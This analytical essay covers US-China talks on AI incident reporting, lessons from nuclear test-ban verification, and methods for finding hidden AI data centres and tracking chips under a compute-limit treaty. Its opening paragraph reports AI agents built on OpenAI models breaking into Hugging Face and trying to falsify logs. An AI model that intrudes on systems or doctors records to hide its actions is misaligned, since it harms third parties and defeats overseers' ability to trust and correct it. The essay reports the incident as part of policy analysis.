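The reporting rules matter because a government cannot pass on information it does not have. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the software platform Hugging Face and tried to falsify the logs. According to OpenAI's report, the company identified its own agents as the likely culprits on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A California law of 2025 allows a longer delay, generally giving developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A New York law that takes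 effect in January 2027 allows 72 hours.

These duties fall on companies. A military laboratory would report to its own commanders, who could classify the incident and say nothing. If the channel covered only commercial developers, it would leave out unmonitored programmes, where an unexplained incident would particularly alarm a foreign government.

The threshold for using the channel is hard to set because one that is too low would produce too many messages and one that is too high would produce none. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI, and thinks anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach the two presidents quickly.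 The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks who would staff each end of the line and whether a stolen model or a market crash would count.

Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social-media account linked to Chinese state television, spoke to people close to the negotiations and set out a more demanding list. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* proposes that the two governments first grade AI risks and agree on what counts as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen when a side fails to report. Penalising a failure to report would take the channel beyond confidence-building, because it requires some way to discover the incident independently.

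A report also has to be believable. Suppose American AI agents enter the control network of a Chinese power company, and the US government calls to say it was an accident. A government that had ordered the attack might make the same call. The message is more convincing if it includes details that would spoil a deliberate attack, such as the agents' internet addresses and the stolen passwords they are using.

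Invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Beijing starts out thinking that an accident and an attack are equally likely. A call with a bare apology, which an innocent government would make 90% of the time and an attacker 60%, would raise Beijing's belief in an accident to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. Full technical details, which an innocent government would send 80% of the time and an attacker only 10%, would raise it to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%.

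The sender may hesitate, because the same details could reveal how its models work or which networks its agents can enter. Triolo therefore thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The United States and the Soviet Union eased a similar problem by agreeing in advance on formats for many missile notifications. From 1988 they sent these through permanently staffed centres, so an officer did not have to decide during a crisis what to disclose.

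### Low expectations and the fear of cheating

Several American specialists doubt that the talks will produce much. Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. China trails the United States in AI but is close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives it little reason to accept limits. McGuire still sees some value in talking, and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic aim is for each side to explain which risks it fears and what it can do about them at home.

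Other critics worry that talks may do harm. Mike Gallagher, who then chaired a congressional committee on China, complained in 2023 of "zombie engagement", meaning that Washington postponed sanctions and technology controls to keep meetings on the calendar. There is no clear sign of this in November 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips abroad three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which still went ahead. Officials may have delayed other measures without outsiders knowing.

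A state that secretly breaks a pledge can also cite the agreement, and a record of polite meetings, as evidence of good faith. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington institute, says that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an opponent does. If American commanders wait for a human to approve each step and Chinese commanders secretly do not, the Chinese side gains the speed that both promised to give up. A Chinese planner could fear the same of the Pentagon.

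Lonergan argues for talks partly because one danger remains even if both sides expect some cheating. Both governments worry about AI becoming involved in decisions about nuclear weapons. A 2021 Chinese position paper warned that military AI could increase strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Even a state that breaks a pledge about human control does not want its rival to mistake a software fault for an attack, so it may use the incident channel honestly while cheating elsewhere.

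This seems right about accidents, where a misunderstanding hurts both sides. It supports the September channel much better than the November understanding, because under the rule on human involvement each side must give up a possible military advantage and cannot check whether the other has done the same. The 2015 pledge had a similar defect, but the victims could at least search their own networks for intruders.

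Some Chinese officials have objected to crisis hotlines for a different reason. American officials recall Chinese counterparts comparing the hotlines to a seat belt for a reckless driver. The Chinese officials feared that if encounters near China's coast became safer, American ships and aircraft would take more risks there. A reliable hotline could likewise make a military more willing to use an untested AI system.

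### What unofficial dialogues propose

Academics, former officials and company researchers have been discussing some of these problems for longer than the two governments have. Their meetings are often called *Track II* dialogues because the participants do not negotiate for their states and can suggest ideas without committing anyone to them.

Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. Its early leaders included John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. In essays published together in 2020, they discussed putting some targets off limits to AI-enabled weapons and protecting nuclear command systems from cyberattack. The group later published a glossary of AI terms in English and Chinese. Two governments that cannot define "incident" or "human control" will struggle to agree on when to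 call each other.

Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together prominent Chinese and Western scientists. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. In Venice that September, they called on states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to fund research on verification, including ways to check a developer's safety claims without exposing its secrets. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to set red lines that outsiders could verify.

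A 2023 workshop organised by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, produced a more practical list. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) includes hotlines, shared incident reports, published descriptions of models, and joint exercises to look for a system's weaknesses. Companies could start on several of these without a treaty.

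Participants in such meetings can explain how their governments think, but their agreement on a red line is little evidence that either military will respect it. The meetings are more useful for working out verification methods in advance, so that officials can adopt them if their leaders permit real checks.

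## The test-ban talks and the cost of admitting inspectors

The 1972 naval agreement needed no inspectors because the other ship's crew saw every breach. An underground nuclear test has no such witness. Foreign scientists may record a tremor, but around 1960 they could not always tell whether a bomb or an earthquake had caused it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete test ban in 1958 and spent much of the next five years arguing about who could inspect the sites.

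### Three inspections or seven

American officials believed they could detect tests in the air or the sea from outside Soviet borders, but thought the Soviet Union could hide underground tests of less than five kilotons, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. Washington therefore wanted the right to send teams to the sites of suspicious tremors, up to a fixed number each year.

Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that Moscow proposed three inspections a year in August 1960, against an American figure of 20, and withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, revived the offer in December 1962, believing that he was accepting an American one. Soviet diplomats had understood the US negotiator, Arthur Dean, to say that Washington might settle for two to four. Dean insisted that he had said eight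 to ten, of which only two had to be in areas without earthquakes. He had been speaking informally and without an interpreter, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven.

The gap between three and seven looks trivial, but a made-up example suggests that it mattered. Say that seismologists cannot explain 70 Soviet tremors in a year, and that five of these are secret tests. Inspectors who pick three tremors at random have a 20% chance of reaching at least one test. With seven picks the chance is 42%, and with 20 it is 82%. On these numbers, Washington had already given up more assurance by coming down from 20 than it would have lost by accepting three. (Real inspectors would have done better than chance by choosing the most suspicious tremors, and worse if they reached the right valley and missed the shaft.)

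Khrushchev said he objected to inspections because they could be used for espionage. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) offered to accept any reasonable precautions on the journey to a site, provided that inspectors could confirm they had reached the right place and search a limited area. He acknowledged that a tremor might occur beside a secret defence installation and said the two sides could find some arrangement, but he did not describe one. He also promised not to use the inspections to gather other information. But a president who intended to spy would have made the same promise, and the Soviet Union had shot down an American spy plane over its territory in May 1960.

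The two sides also disagreed about whether to settle the number of inspections or the procedures first. In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev about this in a letter preserved in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). Moscow wanted to start with the number, but the Western governments would not agree to one until they knew what an inspection involved. The Western position was reasonable, since seven visits with little access could be less useful than three with a lot.

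On 2 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and would now agree to ban tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Arms Control Association notes that this avoided the question of inspections. In Moscow two weeks later the American envoy, Averell Harriman, repeated that his government did not intend to spy but saw little value in arguing about it at length, according to the State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. The three governments signed the limited treaty on 5 August. Underground testing, the one kind that would have needed inspectors, remained legal, and the United States began preparing larger underground tests that month.

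### A floor and a ceiling on openness

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this kind of deadlock is common. Arms races cost both sides money they could save by agreeing to stop, yet states rarely agree. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors go everywhere. But the inspectors would then also learn how to attack the state.

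In their model, one state (here State A) might arm in secret and the other (State B) monitors it. Let τ be the chance that B detects secret arming while it is under way. An agreement that lasts has to meet two conditions:

- **Transparency:** τ must be high enough that A expects to lose more by cheating than it gains.
- **Security:** τ must be low enough that B would rather keep the agreement than exploit what its inspectors have learned, by attacking A or building up its own forces.

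A simplified version, which leaves out how the two states discount the future and treats the punishment for cheating as fixed, looks like this:

s × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λg − k

w(τ) + c ≤ T

In the transparency condition, λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within the year, *k* is its cost, *g* is what A gains if it succeeds, and *s* is the benefit of the agreement that A loses once B finds out. B finds out either by detecting the work or when the work succeeds and A reveals its new weapon. In the security condition, *T* is the total value of the agreement to both states, *c* is what A could expect if it expelled the inspectors and armed openly, and *w* is what B could expect from a conflict, which rises the more its inspectors have seen.

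Suppose, using invented numbers, that λ is 0.5, *g* is 50, *k* is 1 and *s* is 30. The transparency condition becomes 15 + 15τ ≥ 24, so B must catch cheating at least 60% of the time. Suppose also that *T* is 100, *c* is 54, and B could expect 40 from a conflict without inspections and up to 8 more with them. Then 40 + 8τ can be no more than 46, so τ can be at most 75%. Any inspection system that catches between 60% and 75% of cheating would satisfy both states. But if A keeps other military secrets at the same sites, inspections might be worth up to 20 to B in a conflict. Then τ could be at most 30%, but B still needs at least 60%, so no agreement is possible even though both states would benefit from one.

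If B's satellites and spies already provide the minimum verification it needs, the two states can agree without inspections. The 1963 treaty fits this pattern because it banned tests that other countries could detect from a distance.

Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in several other negotiations. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed general arms inspections because they would reveal that some stocks had fallen to "a dangerously low level". Ministers also feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. Britain therefore had good reason to keep inspectors out even though it was not hiding a forbidden build-up.

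They explain Iraq's behaviour in the 1990s similarly. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites such as Saddam's palaces or the offices of a security service that guarded him and hid the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to bring about his overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. These threats to Saddam help explain the obstruction, but until 1995 Iraq was also concealing a past biological weapons programme.

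Coe and Vaynman's account of the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s is less convincing. They argue that spies could count battleships easily and that governments thought smaller breaches mattered little. But the United States missed most of Japan's violations at the time, so the treaties may have depended more on governments' confidence in their spies than on what the spies could find. They also note that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but this doesn't show how much of that arming the trade-off caused.

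### Silos, fermenters and data centres

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) classifies technologies by two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely at a technology that is hard to distinguish, and a close look exposes many unrelated secrets when the technology is highly integrated.

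Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 technologies and split some of them into periods, which gave 29 cases. The table adds AI data centres, which they did not classify.

| | Can observers tell military from civilian use? | How integrated is it? | What states have agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos, from about 1970 | Yes, silos look nothing like civilian launch sites | Little, because long-range rockets do few jobs | Limits that each side checked by satellite |
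| Biotechnology, from 1953 | Rarely, because a fermenter can make vaccines or weapons | Deeply, across medicine and industry | A ban without inspections |
| AI data centres | They can see the building but not the purpose of the work | Deeply, across business, research and intelligence | No binding limits |

Missiles were once harder to check. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on them, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities. The United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets had become larger and visibly different, so American negotiators stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe emphasise the physical differences between the rockets, which a 1971 American intelligence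 estimate described. (Jane Vaynman co-wrote both papers.) The satellites and the rockets changed at about the same time, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone". They place cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970 in it. The only real agreement covering any of these was the Biological Weapons Convention. The pattern is suggestive, but there are only five cases, the researchers classified them themselves, and governments had other reasons to keep their cyber weapons.

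Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too. In the commentary *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), a Canadian university's chief AI officer, places large AI computing clusters somewhere between silos and biotechnology, because they are big industrial sites that need a lot of power, cooling and chips. But their size does not reveal whether the work inside is military.

The wording of a rule can reduce this difficulty. If states must report every training run above a certain size, inspectors do not have to decide which runs are military. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the interwar years, when governments could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles to avoid distinguishing military ones from civilian ones. The economic cost of that ban would have been absurd, but requiring states to report large training runs would cost far less.

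Such a rule does not address integration. Daley points out that monitors who check chip numbers and network traffic might learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work. The problem is worst at State A's laboratory, where anyone who examined the model closely might learn which networks it can break into.

### What counts as adequate

Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (1999) argues that how much certainty a government should demand is a political judgement. Instruments have measurable limits, but somebody still has to decide how much of the remaining risk is tolerable. The United States reduced the number of inspections it demanded from 20 to seven in under three years. Seismology improved over that time, but no scientific result shows that seven was the minimum needed.

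Daley illustrates her argument with *cavity decoupling*, from the test-ban debate. A bomb that explodes in a large underground cavity shakes the ground much less than one packed tightly in rock. An American experiment in 1966 confirmed the effect, with signals roughly 70 times weaker. But a cheat would need to find or dig a suitable cavity, dispose of the excavated rock or salt without attracting attention, and keep radioactive gas from leaking out. Both sides relied on real physics, but opponents of a complete ban could assume that all this would go well, while supporters could stress how much might go wrong.

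The same argument could arise over a limit on AI training. A treaty would have to specify the smallest secret training run that inspectors must be able to detect, and how reliably and quickly they must detect it. An opponent could then describe a run split among fifty small data centres and declare, sometimes correctly, that the whole agreement is unverifiable.

Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role. They say that hawks can block agreements only because the trade-off rules out the intrusive inspections that would satisfy them. This assumes that inspections could satisfy hawks, but they probably would not satisfy those who oppose any limit or who discount every clean inspection, as some governments did before the Iraq war. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives domestic events more weight, arguing that a change of leader or social unrest can create enough uncertainty for rivals to try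 an agreement, sometimes with intensive verification.

### When better monitoring means better spying

Better technology may not ease these problems, even if it lets states learn more with fewer visits. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), an earlier article by Vaynman, explains why. She asks whether a technology improves what states can observe on their own, whether it makes concealment easier, and whether inspectors can show that they control the information they collect. For example, a drone that photographs a declared site may also photograph the air defences next to it.

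Daley extends the argument to AI, which can help analyse the evidence as well as be the subject of inspection. A better monitoring tool can make agreement harder to reach. Suppose that A gives B a monthly total of the chip-hours it has used. With good enough software, B could combine those totals with power data, hiring and published research to work out when A's next model will be ready. A must also worry about what B's future software could extract from figures B has already stored. A therefore hands over less data, which leaves B less certain that A is complying. B's domestic critics then demand more access to compensate, and A becomes more worried about spying.

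This is plausible, but Daley reaches it through a chain of reasoning and offers no AI case where it has happened. It also applies mainly to information that A chooses to provide. A cannot refuse to be photographed from space, and better satellites made the missile agreements of the 1970s easier. Even when A provides the information, the effect depends on whether a new tool exposes more secrets or fewer.

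### Confirming one fact and little else

The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles used inspections that exposed fewer secrets. The United States first demanded inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The negotiators settled on much narrower access. At a Soviet missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments accepted that risk.

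Daley calls the general requirement *filterability*. Inspectors should be able to obtain the fact they need without other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what they took away. This is hard to prove with an electronic sensor, because the inspected state may fear that the sensor secretly records too much, and the inspectors may fear that someone has rigged it to approve everything.

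For nuclear warheads, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method in 2014 that avoids recording the secret at all. It adapts the *zero-knowledge proof*, a technique from cryptography that convinces someone a statement is true and tells them nothing else. The aim is to show that a warhead awaiting dismantlement matches a genuine one. With illustrative numbers, it works like this:

1. The inspectors choose a warhead from a deployed missile to serve as the reference, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. The host presents a second warhead that it says is identical.
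2. The host prepares two sets of detectors out of the inspectors' sight. These contain a gel in which passing neutrons leave tiny bubbles. If a genuine warhead should let 300 countable neutrons through at a certain point, the host loads the detector for that point with about 700 bubbles in advance.
3. The inspectors toss a coin to decide which set goes behind which warhead. The host has claimed that the sets are the same, so it has no honest reason to object.
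4. A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead and adds its bubbles to those already there.
5. The inspectors count the totals. For a genuine warhead they come to about 1,000 at every point, give or take 32 or so through chance, whatever the design. A fake that lets 420 neutrons through would show about 1,120.

The host could cheat by loading only 580 bubbles into the set meant for the fake. But half the time the coin toss would put that set behind the real warhead, where the total would be about 880. A cheating host therefore has a 50% chance of escaping detection in one round and about a 3% chance over five. A mismatch would also reveal something about the design, so even an honest host has a reason to prepare the detectors carefully.

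The Princeton group that developed the method demonstrated it in 2016 with arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes. The experiment showed that the method could compare objects without revealing their shape or composition, but the group did not test it on a warhead. The method also cannot detect warheads that the host has hidden elsewhere.

AI developers could use the same principle to prove that a model in use is the one they tested, or that a training run stayed below a limit. Cryptographers can already prove that a language model produced a particular answer without disclosing its parameters, though this takes far longer than producing the answer. Daley reports that researchers have also measured and reduced the information leaked in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He considers it unproven that a whole monitoring system could do this against a determined state. Comparing models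 is in one way easier than comparing warheads, because two digital copies either match exactly or do not. But such a proof covers only the model that A submits, so B would still need some account of A's other computing.

### Testing before the treaty

Scientists from rival states can study such methods before their governments agree on anything. The Group of Scientific Experts, which began work in Geneva in 1976, brought together seismologists from East and West to design a worldwide system for detecting nuclear tests. The group ran large trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995, in which stations in dozens of countries exchanged recordings. Governments later built much of the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, on this work. In 2006 the network detected North Korea's first test, which had a yield of less than one kiloton, far below the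 five kilotons that worried American officials in 1963.

The treaty also allows on-site inspections if at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council approve. None has happened, because the treaty has never taken effect. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and opponents again argued that it could not be verified. Two decades of joint testing had greatly reduced the scientific uncertainty, but there was still no agreement on how much certainty was enough.

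Daley recommends a similar effort for AI but thinks two decades would probably be too long, because training methods change too fast. He suggests short rounds of testing by government agencies, AI companies, chip makers and independent scientists, perhaps starting as separate national exercises. These tests would measure what each method detects, what information it leaks and how soon it gives warning. For example, one team could hide an undeclared training run in its own data centre while another tried to find it from the agreed records and a third tried to extract commercial secrets from the same records.

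## Searching for hidden AI data centres

The first inspectors to visit Tarmiya in Iraq mistook an enrichment plant for a chemical works, although its huge electricity supply was a clue to its real purpose. Large AI data centres also need a lot of electricity. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW), roughly as much as 8,000 American homes, and nearly all of that power turns into heat that the operator has to remove. State B can look for the cooling equipment in satellite images and compare what it sees with electricity records and chip sales. This works well for the biggest sites, but a state that intends to break a rule can build smaller ones.

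### Fans, generators and substations

The most detailed public survey comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. Its *Methodology* names three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a factory or warehouse. Cooling units with fans on top stand on the roof or around the walls. Backup generators, usually diesel, sit in a row beside the building. A substation nearby brings in power from the grid.

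An analyst can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. Epoch studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit removes, given its type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Its estimates are usually less accurate, and it expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Confusing one kind of equipment with another causes much larger errors. Epoch's first estimate for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin was an implausible 1.5 GW, because its researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

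Satellite images are especially useful for tracking construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares the developer Khazna's announcements about a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with images of the site. Khazna said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel still looked incomplete in August.

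Aerial photographs have also exposed a breach of a permit. The AI company xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, but photographs taken from a chartered aircraft in April 2025 showed 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Residents complained, and xAI began removing the extra turbines. The photographs could reveal the breach because the permit limited the number of turbines, which can be counted from the air.

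A data centre's appearance changes little once it is running. Pictures cannot show which chips are inside, and Epoch often cannot tell who is using them, because rental agreements between AI companies and data-centre owners are often secret. Some older designs have no obvious cooling equipment outside, including standard Amazon buildings that can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

Heat may help reveal hidden data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes infrared images as particularly promising, because computing equipment gives off heat that is difficult to mask. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can distinguish warm features about 3.5 metres across, which should be enough to pick out a building. But the Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal images of data centres as a subject for future research,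 so it is too early to say how many sites such images would reveal.

Electricity records can also help identify data centres, which draw almost the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Wasil and colleagues suggest using the energy a site receives to estimate roughly how much computation it has done. Economists already use electricity figures in a similar way to question China's reported growth. A site's electricity records are hard to get, because either the other country's power companies must cooperate or spies must obtain the data.

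Chip purchases can also help reveal hidden data centres. Customs officials might notice a country importing far more AI chips than its declared data centres could use, and governments could require banks to report unusually large orders. The United States already checks what foreign buyers do with American military equipment, before and after delivery, and Wasil and colleagues suggest doing the same for chips.

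Combining detection methods has been compared to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. If three methods each missed half of all hidden sites, independently of one another, only one site in eight would escape all three. But a state that hides a data centre will presumably try to defeat every method it knows about. The methods would then tend to miss the same sites, and many more than one in eight could escape.

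### What searches have found so far

In November 2025 Epoch AI's map covered an estimated 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, which totalled about 20.2 million H100-equivalents, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026 Epoch AI's estimate had risen to 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The map covers 96 sites. The largest by computing power is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI puts at 1.11 million H100-equivalents.

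The 15% and 46% figures do not measure how hard data centres are to find. Epoch looks mainly for the largest sites, most of them in the United States, and starts from company announcements, news reports and permits. Most of the owners were not hiding their sites. For example, Epoch's researchers recognised Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, only after the New York Times had reported that the company was building there. Epoch also acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a lot of compute. Because the survey covers the most visible sites, mostly in a very open country, it is a poor guide to finding a secret data centre in a closed one.

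Finding a hidden data centre is much harder without leads. Commercial satellite images cost at least $15 per square kilometre, so photographing all of China once would cost at least about $144 million. The American and Chinese governments have their own satellites and would not pay this, but somebody would still have to examine the pictures. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that satellite images are well suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic.

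Software could do some of the searching. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that classifies satellite images by whether they show a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that it identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the four was a small university cluster.

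This is the closest we have to a measured detection rate, but it is weak evidence. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program could start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites the sample contained. If there were 20, for example, a program that misses one site in seven would still have about a 5% chance of finding them all.

They also give no false-alarm rate, which would matter a great deal in a real search. In a country with 200,000 large buildings, five of them secret data centres, a program that found all five but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would list about 2,005 buildings. Analysts could narrow the list with power and purchase records, but they could hardly demand an inspection of every building on it.

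### Counting the owners

Epoch has had more success identifying who owns the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to specific companies. (Koopmanschap and Barten call these chips, but the unit appears to be the H100-equivalent, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at about a quarter of the world total.) Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own over 70%.

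That leaves 4.5 million. Epoch AI attributes about 1.12 million of these to Chinese buyers, whom it counts as a single group, and 3.36 million to "other" owners. Most of these other owners are probably not hard to identify. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and businesses that run their own models among them. CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller cloud companies, has 850 MW of data centres.

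Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder too, leaving around a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is not very reassuring, since a cluster that size would be about as large as Colossus 2.

The total is uncertain as well. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates sales from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of its 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The world total should be more accurate than the figure for any one chip, but a 5% error would still amount to another million H100-equivalents. Epoch does not track which country each chip is in, and the owner does not reveal this, because American companies often build data centres abroad.

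### Four sizes of data centre

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, looked at how detection changes with data centre size. The table summarises their findings.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could see | If nobody hides it | If the state hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | A very large site with extensive cooling and power equipment | Satellites find it reliably | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |
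| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant beside a fairly small building | Mostly detectable | Nobody can rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Much harder to find | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Satellites cannot distinguish it | It hardly needs hiding |

The sharp drop below 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from the cooling. Cooling towers are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers beside such a small building is unusual enough to justify closer inspection. A 1 MW data centre can use the same chillers as a supermarket, and a 0.1 MW one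 can use a type of cooling equipment found on 43% of all American commercial buildings.

Power records are less useful for finding smaller data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Even at 10 MW, a steady load could also come from a smelter, a paper mill or one of 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States. At 0.1 MW, millions of ordinary businesses have similar power bills.

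Other intelligence methods do not obviously fill the gap. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays on the site's internal network, so an outside eavesdropper intercepts little of it. Sensors can pick up the vibration of pumps and fans, but only close to the building, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country.

A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence of compliance when it would have been likely to find a violation. Suppose state B is 70% confident that state A is complying. B searches for a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which it would find 80% of the time if the site existed, and finds nothing. Its confidence rises to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or 92%. If the site would have only 1,000 H100-equivalents and a similar search would find it 5% of the time, finding nothing would raise B's confidence from 70% to only 71%.

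Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests mainly on one piece of public research, Clymer's. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already have better methods than those published. They also say they know too little about deliberate concealment, the case that matters most for a treaty. They consider only technical feasibility, so they leave out legal and commercial obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what should happen after someone finds a hidden site.

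### A month in a one-megawatt building

How much this matters depends on where a treaty sets its limit. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a certain size. The lowest limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, comes from a draft treaty by MIRI researchers. One of the other proposals sets the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, and two set it at 10²⁷.

Suppose that each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the 40% of peak speed assumed in the first section. A thousand of them would do 4 × 10¹⁷ a second and reach 10²⁴ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The next table repeats the calculation for other cluster sizes, assuming that the chips run without interruption and that larger clusters are just as efficient.

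| Limit in FLOP | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

The stricter a treaty's limit on training runs, the less satellites can do to enforce it. A run at the lowest limit takes a month in a building that looks like a hospital or hotel from above, and Clymer's program missed every example of that size. A run at the highest limit needs either a very large site or a government willing to wait a long time for the result.

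The training could easily take less than 29 days. An H100 is about twice as fast with shorter, 8-bit numbers, which Epoch believes most leading developers now use in training. At 40% of that speed, 1,000 H100s would need about 15 days. Newer chips also do more calculation for the same electricity, so a one-megawatt building will hold more H100-equivalents in future.

State A's laboratory would need even less computing power because it starts from a borrowed model. MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of an existing model. A hundred H100s, which would fit in a shipping container, would take 29 days to reach it. State B would have practically no chance of finding that container in satellite images unless somebody told it where to look.

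### Tracking chips from the factory

Many researchers would therefore rather keep track of the chips than search for the buildings. Scher and Thiergart give four reasons. Secret data centres may be hard to detect. Several sites can work together on one training run, so the size of any single building may reveal little. Chips are more directly tied than buildings to the activity a treaty would regulate. Finally, very few companies can make the chips.

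Advanced AI chips depend on a few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration makes it feasible to follow every new AI chip through manufacture, testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre. As a last resort, governments could stop production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor.

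Probably nobody could now build a secret factory for leading AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. This may change if weaker chips become good enough for dangerous work. Even then, the factory should be easier to find than the small data centres that would use its chips.

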